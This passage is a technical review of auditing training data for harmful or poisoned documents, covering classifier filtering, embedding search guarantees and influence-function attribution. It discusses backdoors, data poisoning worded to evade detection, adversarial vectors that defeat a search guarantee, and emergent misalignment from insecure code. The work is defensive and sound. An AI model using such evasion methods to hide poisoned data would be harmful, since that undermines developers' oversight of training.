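The filtered models also relearned the knowledge slowly, resisting 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text. This may not hold for all models, since *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning could undo filtering in protein language models with relatively few resources. On labelled test documents, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% to 58%. O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the classifier's recall.

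*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of its pretraining data. A small language model scored every document, and Anthropic removed those above a threshold. Filtering lowered the trained model's accuracy on dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The trained model's accuracy on harmless subjects did not drop significantly.

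Chen and colleagues don't give the share of data removed or the recall in the corpus. On synthetic test documents, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.94. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision can't exceed 1, so an F1 of 0.94 implies a recall of at least 0.94 / 1.06, or about 89%. The researchers also read samples of the flagged documents and found that they matched the target, which is evidence of precision rather than recall.

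The two filters in the table removed very different numbers of final-phase documents but produced similar biology scores, so a trained model's ignorance is poor evidence of how many relevant documents its filter missed. Knowledge of a broad field comes from a great many documents, so a filter can suppress much of it even with imperfect recall. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing medical text set a 1.8-billion-parameter model back as far on medicine as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power. A backdoor, by contrast, may need only 250 documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

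### Choosing a threshold

A classifier scores each document and flags those that score at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold adds documents to the flagged set and removes none, so the number of misses can only fall or stay the same, but there are more documents to review.

When O'Brien and colleagues lowered the threshold of their two-stage filter from 0.5 to 0.0105, the share of final-phase documents it removed rose from 2.02% (about 1.8 million) to 4.96% (4.4 million). An auditor reading the additional 2.6 million documents at one minute each would need about 22 years of full-time work. Without measuring recall at both thresholds, nobody can say how many relevant documents the auditor would find.

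A developer can avoid the reading by deleting everything the filter flags, as both groups did. If precision is low, the developer then loses useful training data instead of spending more labour. But the developer no longer learns how many relevant documents the search found, and so needs a separate estimate of prevalence to bound recall.

There is some evidence that misses do more damage than false alarms. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) studied a method that keeps bad training examples but attaches an instruction to them, meant to stop the model from behaving badly elsewhere. When the labelling missed 5% of the bad examples (about 60 of 1,250), the rate of unwanted behaviour elsewhere rose by 7 percentage points. Marking 5% of the harmless examples as bad made no clear difference. Deleting documents is a different remedy, so the exact numbers won't apply, but they support erring towards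 a low threshold.

### Why test recall may not hold in the corpus

Recall on a test set is an average over the kinds of relevant document in that set. For a corpus with several kinds,

recall = sum over kinds of (share of relevant documents × recall for that kind)

Suppose a filter catches 98% of relevant research papers but only 60% of relevant forum posts. Its recall is 98% on a test set of papers, but about 68% (0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 60%) in a corpus where four fifths of the relevant documents are forum posts and the rest are papers.

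O'Brien and colleagues measured 98% recall for their blocklist, but their test contains no evidence about relevant web pages that use fewer than two of the listed terms. Most of the relevant test documents were research papers, or versions of papers that a model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. To add variety, the researchers included 1,027 relevant web documents, but they drew these from pages the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them. Including them raised recall from 98.02% to 98.21% but left the same 194 or so misses, all among the papers and their rewrites.

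On synthetic test documents, Chen and colleagues' best classifier was a large model given written instructions, which had an F1 of 0.96. But when they added it as a second step after the smaller classifier, filtering slightly raised the trained model's score on dangerous questions instead of lowering it. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones for the test ranking to hold.

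A test set can miss the same items as the filter. *DETER* (2026), which studies ways to suppress medical knowledge during training, used the same classifier to select the training data and to define some of the evaluation data. The paper acknowledges that a type of medical text the classifier doesn't recognise could be missing from both.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari propose a stress test for disguised documents. The auditor chooses a way of altering text in advance, such as a paraphrasing model or a set of spelling changes, applies it to known relevant documents and counts how many variants escape the filter. If the auditor tests one random variant of each of 300 documents and the filter catches them all, the auditor can be 97.5% confident that at most 1.2% of such variants escape. The bound holds only for the chosen alterations, and only if the 300 documents are a random sample of all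 relevant ones. Such a sample is hard to get when only a few hundred documents in a billion are relevant.

### Combining filters

An auditor can flag a document if any of several filters selects it. This union misses a document only if every filter misses it, so adding a filter never increases the misses. O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter instead removes a document only if both the blocklist and the classifier select it, which reduces false alarms but can only lower recall.

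To calculate the miss rate of a union, we follow the relevant documents through the filters in order:

miss rate of the union = (share missed by filter 1) × (share of those that filter 2 also misses) × (share of those that filter 3 also misses) × …

A search that keeps every document selected by either filter misses only the documents that both filters miss, regardless of how the filters are related. The common mistake is to estimate that number by multiplying the filters' individual miss rates. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 relevant documents, of which hashing misses 300 and a classifier misses 200. Multiplying 30% by 20% gives 6%, or 60 documents missed by both, but the true number depends on how much the two sets of missed documents overlap.

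| Of hashing's 300 misses, the classifier also misses | Conditional miss rate | Miss rate of the union |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 60 | 20% | 6% |
| 150 | 50% | 15% |
| 200 | 67% | 20% |

The product is correct only in the second row, where the classifier does as well on the documents hashing misses as on other documents. In the last row, the classifier already finds everything that hashing finds.

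Filters that rely on the same clues are likely to catch and miss the same documents. A blocklist of English terms, a hash search based on English documents and a classifier trained on English text may all miss a page in Chinese. Chen and colleagues combined their classifier with a list of names associated with dangerous weapons, flagging any document that either one selected, and saw no consistent benefit from adding the list. They suggest that the classifier already caught much of what the list would find. A new filter is most useful if it relies on a different signal, such as nearby embeddings or a document's estimated effect on the model.

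The auditor can count exactly how many extra documents each filter adds to the review, because that takes no labels. Measuring how many extra relevant documents each filter finds is harder. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari take a random sample of relevant documents and test each filter on those that the earlier filters missed. If the first filter catches 80 of 100 and the second catches 15 of the remaining 20, only five are left to test the third. For the overall miss rate, they recommend counting the sampled documents that every filter misses, which gives a tighter bound than multiplying separate bounds for each filter.

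## Searching by embedding and what a nearest-neighbour index guarantees

A paraphrase or a translation shares few strings with the original, so exact search and hashing tend to miss it. Its embedding may still lie close to the original's. An auditor can therefore search for documents that resemble a query in meaning, where the query is either a description of the harm or a harmful document that somebody has already found. The search has four steps:

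1. An embedding model turns each document, or each passage of it, into an embedding, or vector, often of about 1,000 numbers, and scales it to length 1.
2. The same model turns the query into a vector *q*.
3. For each document vector *v*, the computer multiplies the matching numbers in *q* and *v* and adds up the products. The sum, *q·v*, is the similarity, and it is 1 when the two vectors are identical.
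4. The computer returns the *k* documents with the highest similarity, or every document above a cutoff.

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between *q* and *v* equals 2 − 2*q·v*, so the most similar documents are also the nearest ones.

With a billion documents, the third step takes about a trillion multiplications per query, too many for a service that answers thousands of queries a second.

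### How an index avoids most comparisons

HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) links each vector to a few dozen nearby ones. It also keeps sparser layers of the graph, whose links span longer distances. A search starts at the top layer, moves to whichever linked vector is closest to the query, and drops down a layer when no link leads closer. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the best candidates and follows their links until the list stops improving. A longer list finds more neighbours but takes more time. The search misses a neighbour if no chain of promising links leads to it. On a collection of a million images, Loh and Lee found that about 4% of queries were unreachable in the graph.

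IVF (inverted file) divides the vectors into groups and stores the centre of each group. A search compares the query with the centres, then with every vector in the few groups whose centres are nearest. It misses any neighbour in a group it doesn't search, even one just across the border. The procedure is deterministic, so a query that misses a neighbour once will miss it every time.

Locality-sensitive hashing gives each vector a short code that nearby vectors often share. MinHash does the same for sets of shingles. One method cuts the space with random planes through the origin and records which side of each plane the vector is on. Two vectors at an angle of θ degrees fall on the same side of a random plane with probability 1 − θ/180. The index builds many tables with different planes, and a search examines every document that shares the query's full code in at least one table.

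With 400 hash tables of 20 planes each, a document at 36 degrees from the query matches in any one table with probability 0.8^20, or 1.2%, and in at least one of the 400 with probability 99%. An unrelated document at 90 degrees has only a 0.04% probability of at least one match, so the search is fast because it checks few unrelated documents. At 60 degrees, the probability is 11%. Hashing therefore loses some neighbours, but the auditor can calculate the probability of losing each one, which isn't possible with HNSW or IVF.

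### How a high average hides failed searches

Loh and Lee's tests showed that an index tuned to 99% average recall can leave up to 19% of ordinary queries and 99.6% of unfamiliar ones below that level. Easy queries account for much of the average, so it can reach 99% even when recall on hard queries falls short.

Loh and Lee searched 10 million images for copies of 826 query images, using HNSW with a very long candidate list. The search found 97% of the 6,956 copies, but it found none for 68 of the queries. If each query had represented a different type of harm in an audit, the search would have found no examples of 68 types.

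Better test queries solve part of the problem. When Loh and Lee tuned the indexes on 1,000 real queries like those users would later send, the share below 99% fell to between 4.5% and 18.7% in the cases where the indexes could reach the target. That is no better than the rate for ordinary queries. An auditor looking for a rare harm also seldom has 1,000 past queries to tune on.

### PQR-Search: a guarantee for each query

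Loh and Lee's method, PQR-Search, also sorts vectors into groups, but it then runs a test that takes little compute on the vectors in the groups it doesn't visit. To build the index, it subtracts the group's centre from each vector, applies a random rotation, and stores only the sign of each coordinate as the vector's 1-bit code. The seed for the rotation stays secret.

A search then goes as follows:

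1. It visits the two groups with the nearest centres and calculates the exact distance to every vector in them.
2. It sets a pruning radius *r* equal to the *k*-th smallest of these distances. The search has already found *k* vectors within *r*, so none of the true *k* nearest neighbours can lie farther away.
3. It goes through every vector in the other groups and discards those that, according to their codes, lie outside the radius.
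4. It calculates exact distances for the rest, shrinking the radius as it finds closer vectors, and returns the *k* nearest.

The third step relies on the law of cosines. If *a* is the distance from a group's centre to a document, *b* the distance from the centre to the query, and θ the angle between those two directions, then

distance² = *a*² + *b*² − 2*ab* cos θ

The document is within the radius only if cos θ is at least (*a*² + *b*² − *r*²) / 2*ab*. The index stores *a* and calculates *b* once per group. If *a* and *b* differ by more than *r*, the document is outside the radius, and the search can skip its code. Otherwise, the search estimates cos θ from the code, adds a safety margin, and discards the document only if the total is still below the required minimum.

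Because the rotation is random, the error in this estimate follows a known distribution that doesn't depend on the data. The designer can therefore choose a margin that wrongly discards any given true neighbour with probability at most β. The guarantee for a whole query follows from β:

- On average, the search loses at most *k*β of the *k* true neighbours.
- Recall falls below a target τ only if the search loses at least *m* + 1 of them, where *m* is (1 − τ)*k* rounded down.
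- By Markov's inequality, the probability of that is at most *k*β / (*m* + 1).

Setting β = δ(*m* + 1)/*k* gives

Pr[Recall(*q*) < τ] ≤ δ

For 100 neighbours, a recall target of 90% and δ = 1%, *m* is 10 and β is 0.11%. The index then needs a margin of about 3.3 standard deviations of the error.

The probability is over the random choice of rotation, so the guarantee covers any query, however unusual, provided that neither the queries nor the documents depend on the rotation. Someone who knows the rotation can defeat the guarantee. In a small synthetic experiment, Loh and Lee inserted vectors chosen to fail the test under one particular rotation, and 67 of 68 queries failed. With the same vectors and fresh rotations, the average failure rate was 0.49%, well below the 5% they had allowed. Someone auditing a training corpus can easily meet the independence condition by drawing the rotation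 after the corpus is final, when an attacker can no longer add to it.

An auditor's later queries may depend on the rotation indirectly, because a document found by one query often becomes the next query. If every search has a recall target of 100%, the queries can differ from those that perfect searches would have produced only after some search has failed. By a union bound, the chance of any failure in *J* searches is therefore at most *J*δ. With 1,000 searches and δ = one in a million, this bound is 0.1%. Loh and Lee found that searches with a δ this small took 1.8 times as long, on average, as searches with δ = 1%.

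Loh and Lee also checked the guarantee by experiment. With recall targets below 100%, searches missed the target in 45 of 4,176,000 trials. With a target of 100%, the highest failure rate in the main tests was 16% of the permitted rate, δ. Results so far below the limit might mean that the test was too insensitive to detect failures, so they built artificial data on which the theory predicts a failure rate close to δ. With δ = 1%, they measured failure rates of 0.95% to 0.97%.

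In a typical comparison, PQR-Search took 2.5 times as long to answer a single query as HNSW tuned to 99% average recall, but on a collection of 8.8 million web passages it took 15 to 40 times as long. It was 26 times as fast as exhaustive search when processing queries in batches.

### Why no index can skip most of the corpus safely

PQR-Search looks at a large share of the vectors, but it is fast because it reads very little data for each one. The first test can read 23 bytes per vector, while the original vector takes up 3,072. Loh and Lee proved that any method that guarantees the recall of every query must, in the worst case, look at a large share of the corpus.

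Their proof treats each unvisited vector as a sealed box. The search already has *k* good candidates, and an adversary may have hidden *m* + 1 better ones in randomly chosen boxes. If the search opens none of those boxes, it has exactly the same information as if they contained nothing useful, so it returns its old candidates and misses all *m* + 1. To keep the probability of this below δ, it must on average open at least

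(*N* − *m*)(1 − δ^(1/(*m* + 1)))

of the *N* boxes. With 100 neighbours, 90% recall and δ = 1%, that is about 34% of them. For exact search it is 99%. In this model, even reading a 1-bit code counts as opening the box.

The model covers partition indexes such as IVF but not graphs. Loh and Lee give a conditional result for data structures in general. If the strong exponential time hypothesis (a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems) holds, no index with a practical preprocessing time can guarantee recall in much less than linear time on worst-case data of high enough dimension. Indyk and Xu had already studied bad cases for graph indexes in 2023. Loh and Lee cite an example in which the graph index DiskANN had to examine at least 10% of the data before it found any of the five nearest neighbours. Real collections are usually much easier to search, but an auditor who relies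 on this is assuming that it holds for the corpus being audited.

### Guarantees that cover less

*PUFFINN* (Aumüller, Christiani and colleagues, 2019) describes an index based on locality-sensitive hashing for which the user sets only the memory and the minimum probability of finding each true neighbour. A search examines hash matches until it reaches that probability. The guarantee holds for every query, but it bounds only the expected recall. If each of 100 neighbours has a 1% chance of being missed, the search misses one on average, but by Markov's inequality there could still be up to a 9% chance of missing 11 or more. Loh and Lee found that the public software missed its target at the default setting because it uses a filter that the proof doesn't cover. With the filter off, it met the target but was 27 to 76 times slower than PQR-Search.

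ConANN and CTR use conformal prediction, which turns the errors on calibration queries into a bound on the average error for new queries of the same kind. ConANN sets how many IVF groups each query should visit. CTR checks each HNSW result and sends doubtful queries to a slower exact search. Loh and Lee configured ConANN to lose at most 10% of neighbours on average. On two image collections, where calibration and test queries came from the same source, it lost 10.1% and 9.7%. Yet 27% to 31% of the queries had recall clearly below 90% when averaged over 20 recalibrations, and they were nearly always the same queries. On a text collection, where Loh and Lee calibrated with stored documents and tested with new ones, the average loss rose to 11.8%.

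*SOLO* (Chávez, 2026) shows how to calculate average recall without searching the index. SOLO picks 2% of the stored vectors at random as landmarks and files each document under its nearest landmarks. A search finds the landmarks nearest to the query and examines every document filed under them, so it finds a true neighbour if and only if the neighbour and the query share a landmark. To predict recall, an operator finds the true neighbours of a sample of queries by exhaustive search and counts how many share a landmark with their query.

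On 100 million web passages, the prediction matched the measured recall to within 0.0001, even though recall was only 77% to 90%. Chávez calls the figure a certificate but says it is an average over queries like those in the sample, not a bound or a statement about any single query. With the same setting and the same image collection, coverage was 99.5% for image queries and 92.8% for text queries.

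| Method | What it establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| HNSW or IVF, tuned on test queries | Average recall on those queries | No guarantee for new queries |
| ConANN, CTR | A bound on average loss | New queries resemble the calibration queries |
| SOLO | A prediction of average recall | New queries resemble the sampled ones |
| PUFFINN | A bound on the chance of losing each neighbour | Data and queries don't depend on the hash functions |
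| PQR-Search | A bound on the chance that a query's recall is too low | Data and queries don't depend on the rotation |
| Exhaustive search | All true neighbours, apart from rounding errors | Nothing |

### Exhaustive search in a one-off audit

Unlike a search service, an audit may need only a thousand queries, and nobody is waiting for an immediate answer. Loh and Lee's 32-core server compared 8 to 12 queries per second with all of 100 million vectors of about 100 numbers each, so a thousand queries would take it about two minutes. A billion vectors of 1,024 numbers contain roughly 100 times as much data, so the same job should take about three hours, plus the time to read about four terabytes from disk.

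Comparing vectors is a tiny part of the computation in an embedding search. An embedding model with 300 million parameters performs roughly 600 million operations per token, or 600 billion for a document of 1,000 tokens. Comparing the finished vector with 1,000 queries takes about two million operations, so embedding the document takes about 300,000 times as much computation. The auditor has to do this embedding whichever index they use.

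For a one-off audit, then, there is little reason to accept any loss from the index. PQR-Search is useful when auditors send new queries all day and want answers in milliseconds. It also has a mode that searches for every vector within a chosen distance and bounds the probability of missing any, which suits audits better than returning a fixed number of neighbours. In 50,000 trials on the copied-image collections, 1,850 of which had copies to find, this mode missed none.

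### What perfect index recall leaves out

Even exhaustive search returns only the documents that lie near a query. Suppose 1,000 documents in a corpus are harmful, and 700 of them are similar enough to at least one query to pass the cutoff. An index with 95% recall finds about 665 of those 700. Exhaustive search finds all 700 but still misses the other 300.

A harmful document can lie far from every query because the auditor didn't think of that kind of harm, or because the harmful passage is a small part of a long text whose embedding mostly reflects the rest. An attacker may also have worded the document to keep it far from likely queries. Hu and colleagues wrote poisoned documents that read like routine technical writing. These would probably lie among other technical writing, so a query near them would also return thousands of harmless manuals.

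*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes hidden documents, which can't be the nearest neighbour of any query vector. They can occur when a system compares vectors by dot product without first scaling them to the same length. If three documents have the one-number embeddings 1, 2 and 3, a positive query ranks 3 first and a negative one ranks 1 first, so 2 never comes top. Scaling every vector to length 1 removes this problem because each document is then the best match for its own vector, but the auditor still needs a query close to that vector.

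### Whether one vector can hold enough

There may also be a limit on how many different sets of documents an embedding can return. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions (numbers per vector) it takes before every possible set of *k* documents can be the top *k* for some query. They required each document in the set to score at least 2γ higher than every document outside it, where γ is called the margin. The answer is at least

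*d* ≥ log(number of possible sets) / log(1 + 1/γ)

The proof compares two different sets, where document *i* is only in the first and document *j* is only in the second. The first set's query must score *i* well above *j*, and the second set's query must do the reverse, so the two query vectors must be at least 2γ apart. Only a limited number of points can all be at least that far apart in *d* dimensions.

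For a billion documents and a margin of 0.1, the formula requires at least 17 dimensions for pairs, 713 for sets of 100, and 6,177 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions. Weller and colleagues also optimised vectors directly on the test answers, without any text, and these vectors needed several times as many dimensions as the formula requires. They then built LIMIT, a dataset of very simple questions ("who likes apples?") and statements ("Jon likes apples"), in which every pair of 46 documents is the right answer to some question. Leading embedding models did badly on it.

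Later work suggests that the number of dimensions is not the main obstacle. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) proves that the largest possible margin for sets of *k* documents is about 1/(2√*k*), however many dimensions are used. That is 0.05 for sets of 100 and 0.016 for sets of 1,000. The figures of 713 and 6,177 dimensions are for a margin of 0.1, which is therefore impossible for sets of those sizes. The number of dimensions needed to reach the largest possible margin is proportional to *k* log(*n*/*k*), which grows only slowly with the number of documents *n*. Bangachev and colleagues also found that a different training objective produced working embeddings in far fewer dimensions than the one Weller and colleagues used to optimise their vectors.

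If the embedding space has suitable positions for the queries, the failures on LIMIT need another explanation. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) argues that a model may be unable to learn these positions even when they exist. Another remedy is to give each text several vectors and compare them individually. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) constructed retrieval tasks for which a single vector would need exponentially many dimensions, but a multi-vector embedding of moderate size is enough. On their benchmark, further training improved single-vector models only slightly but improved multi-vector models a great deal. However, storing a vector for every token of a billion documents would take far more space than storing one per document.

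These theorems concern retrieving every possible set of documents with one query each, but an auditor needs to find only one set and can use any number of queries. A search for "instructions for weapon A or weapon B" can be split into a separate search for each weapon. Conditions joined by "and" are harder to split. For example, a search for poisoned documents might look for an arbitrary cue linked to an out-of-place response, where neither part looks suspicious alone. The auditor can instead search for such documents using gradient embeddings, which represent a document's effect on training rather than its meaning.

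## Searching by estimated influence on the model

A search by influence starts from something the model does, such as obeying a hidden trigger, and looks for the training documents that caused it. Those documents don't have to resemble the behaviour. In emergent misalignment, for example, training on insecure code causes a model to give villainous answers, and a search for villainous text would not find that code.

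The usual definition of influence compares two models:

influence of *z* on *q* = loss on *q* after training without *z* − loss on *q* after training on everything

Here *z* is a training document and *q* is a query, meaning a text that shows the behaviour, such as a question followed by the harmful answer. The loss on a text is lower when the model assigns that text a higher probability. If removing *z* raises the loss on *q*, the harmful answer has become less likely, so *z* contributed to it. Measuring this directly requires retraining the model once per document.

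### The influence-function approximation

Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate the difference from a single trained model:

influence ≈ *u*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *v*

- *v* is the document's gradient. It has one number per parameter, which gives how fast the loss on *z* rises as that parameter increases.
- *u* is the query's gradient, calculated in the same way from *q*.
- *H* is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives. It describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters move, and *H*⁻¹ is its inverse.
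- The raised T means that we take the dot product of *u* and *H*⁻¹*v*, as in an embedding search.

The formula assumes that training ends at a minimum of the average loss, where the gradients of all *N* documents sum to zero. Without *z*, the remaining gradients no longer sum to zero, so the parameters settle at a new minimum. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) derive the size of this shift in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*. For one removed document, it is about *H*⁻¹*v*/*N*. Multiplying the shift by *u* gives the change in the query's loss. A ranking can ignore *N* because it is the same for every document.

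Suppose a model has two parameters, the query's gradient is (1, 1), and the loss has a curvature of 4 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. A document with gradient (2, 0) has an influence of 1 × 2 / 4 = 0.5, and a document with gradient (0, 1) has an influence of 1 × 1 / 1 = 1. A plain dot product of the gradients would rank the first document higher. Weighting by the inverse Hessian lowers its score because the rest of the corpus constrains the first parameter more tightly than the second.

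For a model with 7 billion parameters, *H* would have 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns. Most methods therefore replace it with *G*ᵀ*G* + λ*I*, where each row of *G* is one document's gradient and λ*I* adds a small constant to the diagonal so that the matrix can be inverted. They also treat each layer separately. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied a more refined approximation, EK-FAC, to models of up to 52 billion parameters; the previous record was 300 million. But EK-FAC recalculates every document's gradient for each new batch of queries.

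### Storing gradients for later queries

An auditor with many queries would rather calculate each document's gradient once and store it, but size is an obstacle because a full gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the gradient in two steps. Each layer's gradient is a matrix, and LoRIF first shrinks it by multiplying it on both sides by fixed random matrices, which roughly preserves dot products. It then stores the smaller matrix as the product of one column and one row, so a 32-by-32 matrix takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024.

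In the second step, the column and row preserved only 31% to 39% of the squared size of the gradients in a 7-billion-parameter model. This step is still worthwhile because the space it saves allows a larger matrix in the first step, which matters more.

To measure quality, the researchers trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on 100 random halves of a corpus of 232,585 passages, five times each. They checked how well each method's scores predicted which halves would give a low loss on a query. The last column shows the rank correlation between prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect.

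| Method | Storage | Time for 487 queries | Agreement with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours | 0.39 |
| LoRIF, largest setting | 511 GiB | 287 seconds | 0.34 |
| LoGRA, an earlier method that skips the second step | 575 GiB | 211 seconds | 0.31 |
| LoRIF, smallest setting | 4.1 GiB | 3 seconds | 0.14 |
| Dot product of gradients, without *H* | 575 GiB | 210 seconds | 0.06 |
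| Similarity of the model's internal representations | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 seconds | 0.01 |

LoRIF thus comes fairly close to the much slower EK-FAC, though EK-FAC itself agrees only moderately with retraining.

Retraining larger models hundreds of times takes too much compute, so for those models the researchers took one extra training step on the top-ranked documents and measured how much more likely the query text became. For a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, LoGRA needed 1,639 GiB and raised the probability by 0.55%. LoRIF raised it by 0.50% with 81 GiB and by 0.99% with 647 GiB. LoRIF also worked on a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million examples.

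Storage for 2.2 million examples took 81 GiB, so a billion documents would need about 40 terabytes, ten times as much as ordinary embeddings. Calculating the gradients is the greater expense. One GPU took 68 hours to process the 2.2 million examples, each cut to 1,024 tokens, so a billion would take about 31,000 GPU-hours. A large developer can afford that, but Li, Le and colleagues have tested their method at this model size only on fine-tuning data, not on a pretraining corpus.

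### Training an encoder to imitate influence

*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) calculates gradients for only a small sample of documents and queries, and records how similar each pair of gradients is. It then trains a small text encoder until the similarity between embeddings reproduces the rankings by gradient similarity. The trained encoder processes each document once and produces an embedding that can be as short as 512 numbers. With a target model of 4 billion parameters, Influcoder was 35 times as fast as LoGRA.

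In one test, the methods had to find 66 toxic examples in a pool of 10,000. The measure was average precision over all levels of recall, which would be about 0.007 for a random ranking. Influcoder scored 0.65, slightly below the best gradient method (0.66) and above the same encoder without the special training (0.54). But Kachler and colleagues found that it performs significantly worse on kinds of data it did not see in training. A web corpus is full of unfamiliar kinds of text, and an attacker could add another. The encoder also imitates a simplified influence score that leaves out *H* and covers only a small trainable add-on to the model.

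Embeddings like these can go into a nearest-neighbour index, and so can stored gradients, because the score is still a dot product after multiplying the query's gradient by *H*⁻¹. An index guarantee would then cover only the last of several approximations, the search for the documents with the highest estimated scores. It would not cover how well those scores match the results of retraining.

### Tracing lost safety to harmless-looking examples

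*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) simplified LoRIF to filter a whole fine-tuning dataset, dropping the Hessian and calculating gradients only for the model's last four blocks of layers. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, eight GPUs processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular open dataset, in about an hour.

They first tested the method on two models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They collected the models' harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, then compared the gradients of those answers with the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure code examples. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 60.4% of the time for one model and 86.5% for the other, where guessing would give 50%.

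This is good evidence of a causal trace, but it is a long way from a usable search for rare documents. At 86.5%, an average insecure example still scores below 13.5% of the secure ones. If the same held in a corpus of a billion documents, about 135 million harmless documents would rank above an average harmful one. (Ordinary web pages may be easier to separate from insecure code than carefully matched secure code is.)

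For the main experiment, Reddy and colleagues scored every Tulu 3 example by its gradient similarity to 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset. They removed the top 20%, about 188,000 examples, and fine-tuned models on the rest. For comparison, they instead removed either a random 20% or the 20% that a language model rated least safe. The table shows the success rate, averaged over three training runs, of an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request.

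| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | Judge's 20% removed | Gradient method's 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The gradient filter also did best against a second attack, which leads the model towards a harmful answer over several turns, and the models mostly kept their abilities. For the largest model, though, removing random examples already accounted for 2 of the 4.7 percentage points.

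The judge removed between 15.4% and 15.6% of each of three sets of mathematics problems. The gradient filter removed between 7.9% and 19.4%, and in one set it disproportionately removed examples in which a program had crashed. Reddy and colleagues stress that they have not shown that these examples cause harm. A labeller who read the examples would have no reason to mark them as relevant.

The experiment shows that the removed examples, taken together, made the models less safe. Recall can't be calculated from it, because nobody knows how many similar examples are among the 751,000 that remained. The attacks that still succeed can't be used to work out that number either, since some of the weakness may have been there before fine-tuning.

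### Removing the top-ranked documents

Li, Le and colleagues removed the documents with the highest scores for each of ten queries and retrained GPT-2 small. Perplexity on the query rose by 0.87 after they removed the top 128 of the 232,585 passages, by 2.9 after the top 1%, by 7.9 after the top 10% and by 13.1 after the top 25%. When they removed the lowest-scoring 1% instead, perplexity fell by 0.7. So the ranking does put documents with a real effect near the top. But the effect never levelled off, and there was no point in the list at which an auditor could have said that the influential documents ended there. (Part of the rise has another cause, because a smaller corpus also meant fewer training steps.)

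Removing whole documents can be a poor remedy even when the ranking is right. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, discuss an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Dropping the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Dropping half of the corpus reduced it by 33% but made perplexity 21% worse. When Coalson and colleagues instead looked for influential tokens and penalised about 2% of them during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and with odd tokens in harmless text.

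### The case against influence estimates

Li, Zhao and colleagues tested whether influence functions can find harmful fine-tuning data. They mixed 20 harmful examples with different numbers of harmless ones, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and used its harmful answers as queries. They then counted how many of the 20 harmful examples ranked among the 20 with the highest estimated influence, which gives the recall of a search that returns 20 results.

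| Harmful examples in the data | Recall expected by chance | Three influence methods | Similarity of internal representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 40 | 50% | 59–66% | 98% |
| 20 of 80 | 25% | 24–34% | 50% |
| 20 of 250 | 8% | 13–14% | 51% |

The influence methods never did much better than chance, and a prevalence of 8% is far higher than a few hundred documents in a billion. In a backdoor test, the influence methods found 73% to 76% of the poisoned examples when the data contained one trigger, but only 25% to 27% when it contained five. Comparing internal representations found at least 91% in both cases.

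The researchers suggest three causes. Approximating the Hessian introduces errors, and with a small added constant the inverse may be close to a multiple of the identity, so that it contributes almost nothing. Fine-tuning may also stop before the model reaches a minimum, or there may be several minima. Most fundamentally, the formula tracks changes in parameters, which may be a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Training on harmful data moved the parameters exactly as far as training on harmless data did, but attacks succeeded 91% of the time after the harmful training and 0.5% of the time after the harmless training.

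The theory also gives reason for doubt. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) points out that influence functions approximate the effect of removing a document and retraining only if the loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped with a single minimum). For neural networks, they instead approximate the effect of removing a document while keeping the model's predictions on the others steady, according to *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (2025).

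Later results answer some of these objections. In the GPT-2 experiment, leaving out the Hessian lowered the agreement with retraining from 0.31 to 0.06. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) gives a more accurate way to calculate the Hessian's effect, starting from EK-FAC and improving the estimate step by step. The choice of method also matters. DataInf, one of the three methods that Li, Zhao and colleagues had tried, scored only 0.15 in Kachler and colleagues' toxicity test, where fewer than 1% of the examples were toxic. In the same test, representation similarity scored 0.40, and two methods that compare the directions of gradients but ignore their lengths scored 0.63 and 0.66.

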